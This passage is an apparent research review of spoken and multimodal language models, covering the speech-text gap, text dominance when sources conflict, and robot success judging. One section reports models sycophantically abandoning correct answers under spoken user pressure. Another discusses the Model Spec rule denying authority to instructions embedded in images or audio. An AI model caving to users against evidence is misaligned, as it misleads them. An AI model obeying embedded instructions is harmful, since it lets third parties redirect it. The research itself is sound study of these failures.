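Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, looked for this correspondence in eight speech models they had trained. At each layer, they matched each text token's vector to the most similar speech vector from a recording of the same sentence. The matched speech vectors occurred in nearly the same order as the words, with an average rank correlation of 0.85, although the training did not explicitly require this.

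Their Alignment Path Score measures how similar the matched vectors are. In its cosine form, it is

$$\mathrm{APS} = \frac{1}{L\,T}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\max_i\,\cos(s_{l,i},\,t_{l,j}),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of text tokens, $s_{l,i}$ the speech vector at position $i$ in layer $l$, and $t_{l,j}$ the vector for text token $j$. A high score means that every word has a close counterpart somewhere in the recording.

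Models with higher alignment scores lost less accuracy with speech. Among models trained with LoRA, which learns small additions to the original weights, the score accounted for 81% of the variation in how much accuracy they lost. The relationship was weak when training changed all the weights. The comparison included several stages of each model's training, so longer training could have improved both alignment and accuracy without one causing the other.

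To test whether poor alignment causes errors, Xiang and colleagues turned speech vectors to point in the same direction as their matching text vectors. Changing the three worst-matched tokens raised one Llama model's score on spoken questions from 45.8% to 49.2%, but lowered another's from 36.5% to 32.9%. The method also needs the text in advance and copies some of the text's content into the speech vectors, so an improvement is only weak evidence that poor alignment causes errors in normal use.

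### Why can similar representations lead to different answers?

Hsu and colleagues also measured similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the words relate to one another in speech and in text. For example, CKA tends to be higher if the vector for "cup" is closer to "sink" than to "put" in both versions. But CKA stays the same if all the speech vectors rotate together. The next layer applies the same weights to speech and text, so it would compute something different from the rotated vectors. The two versions can therefore have the same pattern of relations and still lead to different answers.

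In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the representations of speech and text were most alike in the middle layers, and their effects on the answer diverged later. These effects were measured by the margin, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. Of 1,000 BBH problems, Qwen2.5-Omni solved 233 only when they were written and 107 only when they were spoken. In the last six layers, the margin was 0.14 higher for text on the 233 problems and 0.23 higher for speech on the 107. This shows roughly where the two versions diverge but not why, since a model will usually favour the right answer more strongly in the version it gets right.

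Attention may partly explain why a model handles spoken and written instructions differently. In its last layers, Qwen2.5-Omni typically spread most of its attention over 3.7 times as many positions for speech as for text. Concentrating its attention on fewer speech positions slightly widened the gap between the scores of the two possible answers, whichever answer was correct. This made the model more decisive, but it doesn't show that the model became more accurate.

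### What does the voice add?

Prosody (the pitch, rhythm and stress of speech) can be part of an instruction, as when a speaker stresses "*red* cup" to correct a mistake. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) points out that a cascade can't act on such cues because it discards them before making any decision.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?*, measured what their own model lost and gained when it was given speech instead of transcripts. On tasks that depend mainly on words, it scored 70.4% from transcripts and 53.3% from speech. On tasks that depend on the voice, it scored 44.1% from transcripts and 50.6% from speech. The 17.1-point loss on the first set of tasks was much larger than the 6.5-point gain on the second.

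The gains can look much larger. On the reasoning part of MMSU, a test made mostly from real speech, Hsu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher from speech than from text, and MiniCPM-o scored 26.9 points higher. Some of Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage came from formatting, as the scoring software couldn't interpret 257 of its 2,420 text answers. MiniCPM-o had only four such answers, so formatting can't explain its advantage. Tone of voice probably doesn't explain all of it either. On questions about how a passage continues, both models scored 22.7% from text, close to chance with four options, and at least 99% from speech. The gap suggests that the text version left out some of the speaker's words as well as the tone.

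A model can also detect a cue without using it. Billa could still partly recover pitch and loudness from the last layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Yet a cascade, which had only the words, identified the emotion in lines from the television series *Friends* 51.8% of the time, compared with 39.8% for Ultravox and 43.6% for Qwen2-Audio.

Newer systems haven't solved this problem. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tests whether systems change their decisions when the speaker's voice gives them reason to. Only 11 of 23 systems did measurably better than a cascade. Four model upgrades made no detectable difference, and the upgrade from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash made results slightly worse. Across seven pairs of models, the version built for live conversation was on average 10 points less accurate than its counterpart on multiple-choice questions about recordings with vocal cues.

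### Are models more likely to agree with a mistaken user who speaks?

Suppose the owner asks whether the red cup is in the sink, the model correctly answers no, and the owner insists that it is. A model that gives in is sycophantic: it sides with the user against the evidence. Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing?*, built SYAUDIO, a set of 4,319 audio questions, to measure this. After the model's first answer, the user criticises it, asks "are you sure?" or suggests another option. In a further version, the question itself assumes a wrong answer. The main score is

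$$\mathrm{MSS} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{C}} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i^{(2)} \neq \hat{y}_i^{(1)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of questions that the model first got right, and $\hat{y}_i^{(1)}$ and $\hat{y}_i^{(2)}$ are its answers before and after the user's remark. The score is the share of right answers that the model abandons.

Yao and colleagues then varied the modality of the question and the remark separately, using mathematical and moral questions.

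| Question | User's remark | Qwen2-Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 34.8% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 14.1% |
| Text | Speech | 42.4% | 5.6% | 7.2% | 18.4% |
| Speech | Text | 45.1% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 18.5% |
| Speech | Speech | 80.2% | 20.5% | 23.9% | 41.5% |

With both a spoken question and a spoken remark, the average is almost twice the roughly 23% expected if their effects simply added up.

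Some of the increase may come from confusion, because the score counts any change from a right answer, whichever answer the model moves to. A model that deferred more to spoken remarks should also accept more valid corrections, but models corrected only 22.7% of their wrong answers with speech alone, compared with 30.6% with text alone, perhaps because they partly lost track of the spoken question. Deference also plays a part. In the main tests, where the question was spoken and the remark typed, models that changed a right answer after the user proposed a wrong one usually adopted the user's answer.

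The synthetic voices don't seem to be responsible, because recordings of 100 mathematics questions by three people led to similar conclusions. Background noise had no consistent effect, but faster speech made models slightly more likely to give in to pressure. Training on 5,000 examples made Qwen2-Audio and two other models abandon fewer right answers. A prompt asking models to resist pressure helped less.

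These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer commercial systems may give in less often when the user is wrong. In InteractionBench, GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime and Gemini Live together rejected 15 of 18 false accusations by the user, while three open models rejected 2 of 17.

### Do people prefer the same reply when they hear it?

Developers often train models on human preferences. People compare two replies, usually by reading them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly.

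Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether people prefer the same replies when they hear them as when they read them. They used 100 prompts with two replies each, and a synthetic voice read the replies aloud for listeners. Each of 94 people either read or heard replies and scored them from 1 to 100. Each reply received about nine scores from readers and about nine from listeners. The two groups preferred the same reply on only 53 of the 100 prompts.

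Part of this disagreement comes from close calls, since agreement rose when the researchers counted only clear preferences. Even so, modality shifted preferences by more than chance would explain, in different directions on different prompts. The preferred reply changed on 68% of prompts that needed earlier conversation to make sense, compared with 35% of the others. Longer replies scored higher in both modalities, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers, who could see the length at a glance.

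The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies was also smaller for listeners (27.9 points) than for readers (41.7). A more expressive voice closed roughly 61% of the difference between the two groups, so the original voice's flatness was probably part of the cause.

A reward model trained on readers' choices could therefore push a voice assistant towards replies that listeners like less. Broukhim and colleagues recommend keeping the numerical scores, because a cut-off chosen for text would count many listeners' preferences as ties. They also recommend varying the order of the replies, since people favoured whichever came second. Listeners' preferences take longer to collect, at 136 seconds per comparison against 79 for readers. The replies were written for reading, so listeners and readers might differ less, or differently, over replies written for speech.

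### Can training close the gap?

A language model trained to handle speech can lose accuracy in two ways. The training can lower its accuracy even on text, and the trained model can do worse on speech than on text. On average, Xiang and colleagues' models scored about 25 points lower on speech than the original language models scored on text. The first loss accounted for about 9 of those points and the second for the other 16.

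Distillation addresses both losses. The original language model answers a question as text, and the speech model learns to give the same answer when the question is spoken. Alibaba used a version of this for *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), which had a success rate of 82.0% on spoken tasks, up from 78.4% for the previous version. The new version also had extra training in using tools, so the gain can't be attributed to distillation alone. Teaching models to reason aloud can also help. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) reports a gain of 5.4 points over spoken models that answer immediately.

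Cui and colleagues changed the input as well. Their recogniser produces a transcript and, for each token, a vector that describes how the speaker said it. To make these vectors informative, they trained the recogniser together with a second network that rebuilds the sound from the transcript and the vectors. The system averages the vectors into one and places it before the transcript, so the backbone's input is very close to ordinary text.

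With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, this system lost an average of 0.7 points with speech, compared with 7.1 for SALAD, an earlier distillation method. Without distillation the loss was 13.3 points, so the new input format wasn't enough by itself. On mathematics the full system lost 5.0 points, about a quarter of Qwen2.5-Omni's loss. Training the language model used only about 1,000 hours of audio.

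This design loses detail about the voice. The system chose the right emotion 60.5% of the time and the right accent, from four options, 45.1% of the time. These results are competitive with other speech models, but the backbone is unlikely to distinguish "*red* cup" from "red *cup*" using a single average. A variant with one voice vector for every five text tokens improved accent recognition to 50.2%, but emotion recognition fell to 57.7% and the average loss with speech rose to 1.1 points. None of the tests measured whether the system could identify which word the speaker had stressed.

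Kim and colleagues kept the direct design and trained on about 69,000 hours of speech. They made the number of speech vectors match the number of text tokens, then trained the model to give the same responses as the text model and to make each speech vector resemble its text counterpart. Both parts of the training helped, but when they put more weight on resemblance, performance eventually fell even as similarity kept rising. With a stricter form of matching, accuracy hardly changed on tasks about words (52.9% instead of 53.3%) but fell from 50.6% to 47.9% on tasks about the voice, so making speech too much like text can remove information that only speech carries.

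## When text, pictures and sound disagree, which does a model follow?

A model often receives several versions of the same information, and they can contradict one another. Suppose a robot's owner says "put the red cup in the sink", the speech recogniser transcribes this as "blue cup", and the robot's model receives both the recording and the transcript. The owner would want it to follow the recording. Text dominance is the tendency to follow text when it contradicts an image or sound that someone has told the model to trust. If nobody has said which source to trust, following the text may be reasonable. A related conflict arises when a familiar scene suggests one task and the robot's owner asks for another.

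### The case for text dominance

Billa (2026), in *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, measured text dominance with ALME (Audio-LLM Modality Evaluation), a set of 57,602 conflicts in eight languages. Each item pairs a short clip of natural speech with a transcript that differs from it in one element: a number, an adjective, a time expression or a "not". The prompt warns that the transcript may contain errors and tells the model to answer from what it hears. The model then chooses between two answers, one that fits the recording and one that fits the transcript. The text dominance ratio is

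$$\mathrm{TDR} = \frac{N_{\text{text}}}{N_{\text{text}} + N_{\text{audio}}},$$

where $N_{\text{text}}$ and $N_{\text{audio}}$ count the answers that follow each source. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the transcript in 16.6% of conflicts, GPT-4o in 23.2%, Ultravox in 48.8% and Qwen2-Audio in 63.2%.

To test whether these models were simply bad at obeying instructions about which source to trust, Billa replaced each recording with a transcript made by the speech recogniser Whisper. The models then had to choose between two texts, with the same cues about their reliability. Gemini's ratio fell to 1.6% and GPT-4o's to 0.9%, so both could follow the instruction when the trusted source was text.

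The control used only the 53,747 items in which Whisper transcribed the crucial word correctly, which probably removed some of the hardest recordings. This exclusion can't explain the whole gap, because even if Gemini had followed the transcript on every excluded item, it would still have followed it on about 10.6% of the rest.

Billa concludes that the models understand the audio but can't weigh it against text as well as they weigh one text against another. Mishearing may explain more of the result than Billa allows, at least for GPT-4o, which answered 92.7% of the questions correctly from the recording alone. With two options, a model could get that score by hearing the crucial word 85.4% of the time and guessing otherwise. If it followed the transcript whenever it missed the word, it would do so in 14.6% of conflicts, more than half of the measured 23.2%. The same calculation for Gemini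 gives 5.6%, compared with a measured 16.6%, so most of Gemini's text dominance needs another explanation.

The ratio also depends heavily on language.

| Model | English | Italian | Arabic | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1% | 8.9% | 19.9% | 30.2% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.3% | 21.4% | 25.1% | 30.2% | 42.8% |
| Ultravox | 39.2% | 40.1% | 53.8% | 55.1% | 57.6% |
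| Qwen2-Audio | 69.2% | 70.4% | 50.4% | 51.8% | 56.2% |

GPT-4o was less accurate on Chinese recordings than on English ones (86.0% against 96.3% correct from audio alone). Gemini was about equally accurate on both, but still followed the Chinese transcripts four times as often as the English ones. In the control with two texts, the ratio stayed below 2% in every language. Native speakers checked 40 items each in English, Japanese and Portuguese and judged at least 90% of them valid, but they did not check the Chinese or Arabic items.

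Billa also tried different prompts on Gemini, using the English and Japanese items. With the standard warning, Gemini followed the transcript 19.0% of the time. This fell to 7.9% when the prompt told it to ignore the transcript completely, and to 3.8% when the prompt labelled the transcript as deliberately corrupted. That label is useful only where the transcript is unreliable, because a model that acts on the label will also discard good transcripts.

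Asking Gemini to transcribe the recording before answering raised the ratio to 33.0%. Billa attributes the increase to transcribing strengthening the model's reliance on text. But this prompt also left out the second warning about errors, and the required reply format put the answer first, so Gemini may have been unable to write a transcription before choosing.

### Do newer models still favour text over sound?

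The models in ALME are now old. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (October 2026) covers text that contradicts what a voice reveals, such as who is speaking or whether the speaker is being sarcastic. Six audio models followed the text on an average of 78% of the contradictory items, or 86% excluding sarcasm. Some of these models are also old. Qwen2-Audio, from 2024, showed the strongest bias toward text among those that passed a screening of basic ability.

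*Beyond Text-Dominance* (Yan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten omni models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on sentences paired with contradictory sounds. A model might get the sentence "the bird is squawking" with the sound of an engine, and then have to choose the option that best described what the example was mainly about. All ten models chose the option matching the sentence more often than the one matching the sound. The prompt didn't say which source to trust, so this is a preference for text, not a failure to follow instructions. The result suggests that newer models still give sound less weight than text.

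### The case against a fixed preference

Text has no such consistent advantage over images. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested 13 models with passages that contradicted their usual answers. They asked each question five times without a passage and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then asked it three more times with a passage supporting a different answer, presented either as text or as a picture of the same text. They counted a model as following the passage only if all three answers agreed with it.

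If $F_I$ is the share of questions on which a model follows the passage as an image, and $F_T$ the share on which it follows the passage as text, the image-over-text gap is

$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_I - F_T}{F_I + F_T}.$$

A positive gap means that the image was more persuasive. On each of two sets of questions, nine of the 13 models had a positive gap, though most of the gaps were small. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest, 42.9 on ConflictQA, where it followed about 53% of the passages when they were images and 21% when they were text. GPT-5.4 followed about 41% as images and 30% as text. Text was more persuasive for the older LLaVA models.

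In REST, most models solved problems less well from images than from text, so a model that is easier to persuade with an image doesn't necessarily read it better. When a model's original belief was right, the passage was false, so following it more readily led to more mistakes.

Lee and colleagues then gave the models two passages at once, one as text and one as an image, that disagreed with each other as well as with the model's belief. They measured the gap in both orders. These are some of the results on ConflictQA:

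| Model | Image first, text last | Text first, image last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79.4 | +84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.8 | +63.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | −38.2 | +79.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | −93.0 | +58.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.6 | −85.7 |

Swapping the order of the image and the text changed the favoured modality for eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. Seven of the eight favoured whichever passage came last. In both orders, Claude favoured the image and LLaVA favoured the text.

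A general habit of believing the last passage doesn't explain this, because the gap never exceeded about 20 points when both passages were text or both were images. The content of the passages also mattered. In ConflictQA, language models wrote the competing passages separately, so the passages differ throughout. The gaps were much smaller in NQ-Swap, where almost the only difference is the name that answers the question.

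### How much does order matter?

In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of order with photographs and real speech instead of printed passages. They gave six small open models an attachment and a user's description of it. For example, a photograph might show a red cup that the description calls blue. The instruction to answer from the attachment always came first and the question always came last, so only the order of the attachment and the description changed.

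Given the attachment alone, the models answered 88.3% to 99.4% of the questions correctly. Adding a false description led many of them to answer wrongly, especially when the description came after the attachment.

| Model and attachment | Attachment first | Attachment last |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, photographs (GQA) | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| Idefics3, photographs (VQAv2) | 66.9% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio, spoken commands (Fluent Speech Commands) | 20.2% | 47.7% |
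| Qwen2.5-Omni, spoken requests (SLURP) | 19.4% | 29.2% |

Each percentage is how often the model gave the answer the attachment supported. Placing the attachment last raised this share in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by 9.8 to 28.1 percentage points. When the description was unrelated, the order usually made little difference, so the effect depends mostly on the two sources disagreeing.

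But order doesn't fully explain text dominance. The models had a clear instruction to answer from the attachment, yet even when the attachment came last, they did so less than half the time in six of the twelve combinations. On the SLURP recordings, none of the three speech models did so more than a third of the time.

An earlier study of images and text, *Words or Vision* (2025), found the opposite effect of order, with models following the text more when the image came last. Li and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and traced it to the prompt's layout. The earlier study had put the task instructions and a warning about misleading text in the same block as the description, so they moved with it. On 807 questions that the model could answer from either the image or the text alone, putting the image last lowered the model's use of the image by 28.6 points under the original layout,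 but raised it by 9.5 points when the same instructions and warning stayed at the start.

ALME's prompt places the recording before the transcript, and this order favoured text in every speech test by Li and colleagues. ALME's ratios would therefore probably be lower if the recording came last. Billa found almost no effect of position, but only in the control, which used two transcripts. An order effect that appears only when one source is sound could therefore explain part of the difference between the control and the main test.

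### What happens with three sources?

In the main test by Yan and colleagues, a picture, a sound and a sentence each pointed to a different answer. For example, the picture might show a dog, the sound might be a piano and the sentence might describe a passing car. Eight of the ten models chose the picture more than half the time, including Gemini 3 Flash (82%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (72%). Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the sentence only 7% of the time. No model chose the sound on more than 21% of the items.

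The other two models, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the sentence 52% of the time. Without the sound, though, both chose the picture more often than the sentence. A fixed ranking of modalities can't produce that result, because removing sound wouldn't change the order of the other two.

In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested conflicts that required reasoning. They gave models facts such as "Bob is curious" as text, synthetic speech or a simple diagram, along with written rules such as "Curious people are purple", so that each of the three sources led to a different answer. The four open models favored different sources, often not the ones they handled best. Baichuan-Omni chose the diagram's answer 49.0% of the time, although in a related test with a single modality and some distracting facts, it was right 60.2% of the time from diagrams and 94.8% from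 text.

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6. Yan and colleagues found that both models followed the picture more than half the time. In *Compose and Fuse*, Qwen2.5-Omni followed the diagram on 17.2% of items and MiniCPM-o on 22.6%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the studies used different kinds of picture and task. A picture of a dog shows the answer directly, but a model has to decode a diagram of Bob's attributes and then combine them with a written rule.

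### Can the findings be reconciled?

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what the prompts asked for.

| Study | Conflicting sources | Did the prompt say which to trust? | What the models followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billa | speech and a transcript | yes, the speech | the text in 17% to 63% of conflicts |
| Li and colleagues | a photograph or speech, and a description | yes, the attachment | the text in many cases, but less often with the attachment last |
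| Lee and colleagues | a typed passage and a printed one | no | often whichever came last |
| Yan and colleagues | a picture, a sound and a sentence | no | usually the picture |
| Wang and colleagues, *Compose and Fuse* | a diagram, speech and a sentence | no | a different source for different models |

Only the studies in the first two rows measure text dominance as failure to follow an instruction, and both found it. The others measure which source a model prefers when it hasn't been told which to use. A model can prefer pictures without such an instruction and still give too much weight to text when told to use a recording.

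Which source a model follows also depends on how easily it can use each one. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) blurred images in three steps and gave them to Qwen3-VL-8B, first alone and then with contradictory text.

| Image | Correct from the image alone | Follows the image in a conflict | Follows the text in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
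| Slight blur | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| Moderate blur | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| Strong blur | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

It makes sense to rely more on text when an image is blurred, but the model did so too much. At moderate blur, it could still answer more than three-quarters of the questions from the image, yet when the text and image conflicted, it followed the image only one time in seven. Small differences in image legibility could therefore lead two tests to find opposite preferences.

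Lee and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL cut its images into 336-by-336-pixel views, as LLaVA does, and its gap on NQ-Swap went from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. Legibility may explain this result too, because the smaller views could have made the printed passages harder for Qwen to read. When LLaVA was made to resize images as Qwen does, its preference hardly changed, so image processing can't be the only cause.

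The choice of questions can have an equally large effect. With no instruction about which source to trust, Qwen3-VL-8B followed the image on 93.1% of items in one of Pan and colleagues' four sets of conflicts and on 20.1% in another, so neither a preference for images nor a preference for text describes its behavior on both sets.

On the available evidence, models tend to follow text over sound, including some recent models. Their preference between text and images depends on the model, the order in which the evidence appears, the legibility of the image and the task. The study of evidence order tested only small open models, so current commercial systems may be less sensitive to order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its choice on only 4.4% of ConflictQA items when the order changed, compared with 66.6% for InternVL3-8B.

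### Where does the model settle on a source?

Yan and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer of the open models they tested to predict which source the model would follow. Its accuracy was generally close to chance in the first 30% of layers, then rose sharply between 40% and 70% of the way through the layers, reaching about 90% in Qwen2.5-Omni. The researchers then used the classifier to detect hallucinations, such as a model reporting an object that isn't in a photograph. On one test of such errors, it gave a hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a correct one 94% of the time, averaged over three models. On the other tests, that figure ranged from 72% to 89%. The classifier is therefore a useful warning signal, but these results don't show that a preference for one modality caused the errors.

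Pan and colleagues changed the model's computation to find what causes it to follow the image or the text. Each layer has several units, called heads, that compute attention in parallel. They recorded each head's output when the model had only the image, inserted that output while the model was handling a conflict, and checked whether the answer moved towards the image. They did the same with the text. They gave high scores to heads that moved the answer in both cases and selected the top 30 out of more than 1,000, using only ten examples.

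To make the model favour a trusted source, they changed the attention scores in those 30 heads:

$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = s_{ij} + \alpha c\,\big(\mathbb{1}[j \in \text{trusted}] - \mathbb{1}[j \in \text{other}]\big),$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the original attention score from position $i$ to $j$, $c$ is the head's influence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the change. Positions in the trusted source gain weight, positions in the other source lose it, and the question's own positions keep their scores.

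Without an instruction about which source to trust, Qwen3-VL-8B followed the image in 47.3% of the conflicts in one test set. Telling it to answer from the image raised this to 61.1%, and steering it by changing selected attention heads raised it to 79.5%. Changing 30 random heads had no effect. However, the model got 85.4% right from the image alone, so steering is worthwhile only if the second source may also contain something useful. The text often does, and accurate text raised the score to 94.5%. Pan and colleagues therefore tested a version that steers strongly only when the image alone and the text alone lead to different predictions. This version kept most of the benefit of accurate text, but it needs a separate prediction from each source.

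### How far does training help?

Fine-tuning has reduced these preferences, but with side effects. Billa trained Ultravox on conflicts about numbers and adjectives, then tested it on negations and times. Training small additions to the language model lowered the text dominance ratio from 49.4% to 25.5%. Training only the adapter, which converts sound into vectors for the language model, raised the ratio to 75.9%. Billa infers from this that the problem is in how the language model weighs text and audio, not in the audio input.

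Both kinds of training badly damaged Ultravox's ability to answer from a recording alone. The language-model training reduced its accuracy from 80.1% to 56.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet when the recording and transcript conflicted, it chose the recording's answer about 75% of the time. It must have been using the transcript as well, perhaps by detecting a mismatch and choosing the option that the transcript didn't support. That rule would work with two options but not in ordinary conversation. The model may also have done badly with recordings alone because its new training always included a transcript.

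Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,620 examples, most of which paired a question with a misleading printed passage and the correct answer. On ConflictQA, training reduced the image-over-text gap from 73.8 to 52.0 when the image came last, but barely changed it when the text came last (−69.0 to −67.1). This is to be expected, because the training penalised trust in misleading images but not in misleading text. The model did become more selective, following misleading single images less often (83.3%, down from 92.9%) and reliable ones slightly more often (83.9%, up from 80.4%). A second training method, which rewarded the correct answer over the misleading one, made the preference for text much stronger when text came last.

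A prompt asking Qwen2.5-VL to consider both sources reduced its gaps more than fine-tuning did, to 45.7 with the image last and −17.5 with the text last. But the same prompt increased GPT-5.4's preference for images from 1.8 to 71.3 with the text last, so a prompt that works for one model may not work for another. For audio models, *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) notes that most earlier remedies relied on training, and proposes a method that changes the model's internal activations without training.

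### Should a model obey words in a picture or a recording?

Using a source as evidence is different from following its instructions. If a note on the fridge reads "the red cup is cracked", a robot can use it as evidence about the cup. If the note reads "throw away the red cup", the robot also has to determine whether its owner wants it to obey the note.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command (OpenAI, 2025). Fixed root rules come first, followed by instructions from OpenAI's system messages, developers and users, and then guidelines that context can override. Images, recordings, quoted text and the results of software tools have "No Authority", so a model should ignore instructions in them unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. If a user types "do what the note on the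 fridge says", the note gains authority for that task.

The first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, already required models to treat instructions in such material as information, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, still puts the chain of command at the core of the Spec.

Speech is a problem for this scheme because OpenAI counts audio as multimodal data. Read literally, that gives a spoken request no authority by default, while the same words typed would have the user's authority. A voice assistant can't work that way, so someone higher in the chain presumably has to delegate authority to the user's voice. The model then has to distinguish that voice from a television in the background.

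The chain of command also determines what a model should do in many of the conflict tests. A typed request to answer from a recording has the user's authority, so the model should use the recording as evidence, though it shouldn't obey commands in it. By that standard, GPT-4o failed to follow the user's instruction in up to 23.2% of ALME's conflicts, apart from cases where it misheard. If the prompt doesn't name a source, a model that prefers a picture isn't breaking any rule.

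OpenAI has published little about how well its models apply the rule to images and sound. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72% of 596 prompts and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Those prompts cover only text, and OpenAI tests behaviour with images internally. Denying images authority over a model's actions also does not make the model sceptical of the claims in them. GPT-5.4 was more likely to abandon its own answer for a passage printed in an image than for a typed one.

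When the source of an instruction is unclear, the Model Spec tells models to lean towards asking the user before doing anything that could cause harm. Li and colleagues suggest catching some doubtful cases by swapping the order of the sources and running the model again. If the answer changes, the system can flag the disagreement or ask the user. The check requires a second run, and it would miss many errors by a model like LLaVA-v1.6, which followed the text in both orders.

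## Can a model tell from video whether an instruction has been carried out?

After a robot tries to put the red cup in the sink, software has to decide whether the robot should stop, try again or move on to the next job. Developers increasingly use a multimodal model for this decision, which compares a recording of the attempt with the instruction. They also use its judgements to select training data, rank robot models and reward a robot during training. A model that judges the video wrongly can therefore change what the robot learns.

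Many instructions describe changes over time. "Open" means going from closed to open, "return the cup to the shelf" implies that the cup was there earlier, and "stop before the glass is full" depends on when the pouring ended. A single frame often fits both success and failure. For example, a cup in mid-air above the sink may be on its way in or out. Some methods still predict success from one image, as the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes, while others estimate progress from a whole video.

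### One drawer, two instructions

Suppose a clip begins with a closed drawer and ends with the drawer fully open. Let $d_t$ be how far open the drawer is at time $t$, from 0 to 1. The correct progress scores are

$$p_t(\text{open the drawer}) = d_t, \qquad p_t(\text{close the drawer}) = 1 - d_t.$$

Changing only one word of the instruction, or playing the clip backwards, makes the score fall over time instead of rising.

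| Clip | Instruction | Correct score at start, middle and end | Score that only tracks elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | open the drawer | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Forwards | close the drawer | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Reversed | open the drawer | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Reversed | close the drawer | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

The middle frame should score 0.5 in every row, so a judge can't use it to tell which way the action is going. The last frame would be enough here, but not for "open the drawer and close it again", because it would look the same if the robot had never moved.

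A model meant to track progress on a task can easily learn to track elapsed time instead. Developers often train progress models on successful demonstrations and label each frame with the fraction of the video that has passed. According to *Yuheng* (2026), this makes models overestimate progress when a robot stalls or undoes some of its work. Some developers add reversed clips with falling labels. But *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a real setback, such as a dropped object, happens forwards in time. Reversed clips suit drawers better than most objects, since a reversed video of a drawer opening looks much like a drawer closing.

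In a test close to the first half of the example, Liang and colleagues also had models score the same moment of an attempt under two instructions, a narrow one that the robot had completed and the full one that it had not. General-purpose models gave the completed instruction the higher score in 68% to 90% of 322 pairs. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a model built to score robots, did so in only 29% to 38%, so their scores depended much less on the instruction.

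### How often do models mistake failure for success?

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, showed 13 models 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources and asked whether each attempt had succeeded. Three-quarters of the failures had happened naturally, while people had staged or constructed most of the others. The main score is balanced accuracy,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{successes recognised}}{\text{all successes}} + \frac{\text{failures recognised}}{\text{all failures}}\right),$$

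which is 0.50 for a model that always gives the same answer. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 0.77, or roughly one wrong judgement in four.

A failure detector can have high accuracy and still be useless if most of the videos it is tested on are failures. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to find robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the videos in that test were failures, so a detector could get nearly the same score by answering "failure" every time. On 60 videos from the same source, half of them successes, RoboFAC-7B identified all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. All five specialised detectors in FailBench scored below the general models they were built from, though two of the differences were tiny.

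Scores are much higher when the test videos resemble the training videos. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new episodes from one type of robot arm, the SO-101. FailBench includes 300 attempts by SO-101 arms, and its best model scored 0.78 on them. The two sets contain different tasks and the studies tested different models, so the gap doesn't measure how much RoboJev's score would drop on other videos.

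In FailBench, how well models judged success depended more on the kind of evidence required than on the type of robot. Models did well when they could see which object had moved, but scored close to chance when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. No model scored above 0.60 on the assembly tasks. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's overall score by only 2.3 points. Four of FailBench's sources had also recorded force or sound, which might settle some of these cases, but the models received only images.

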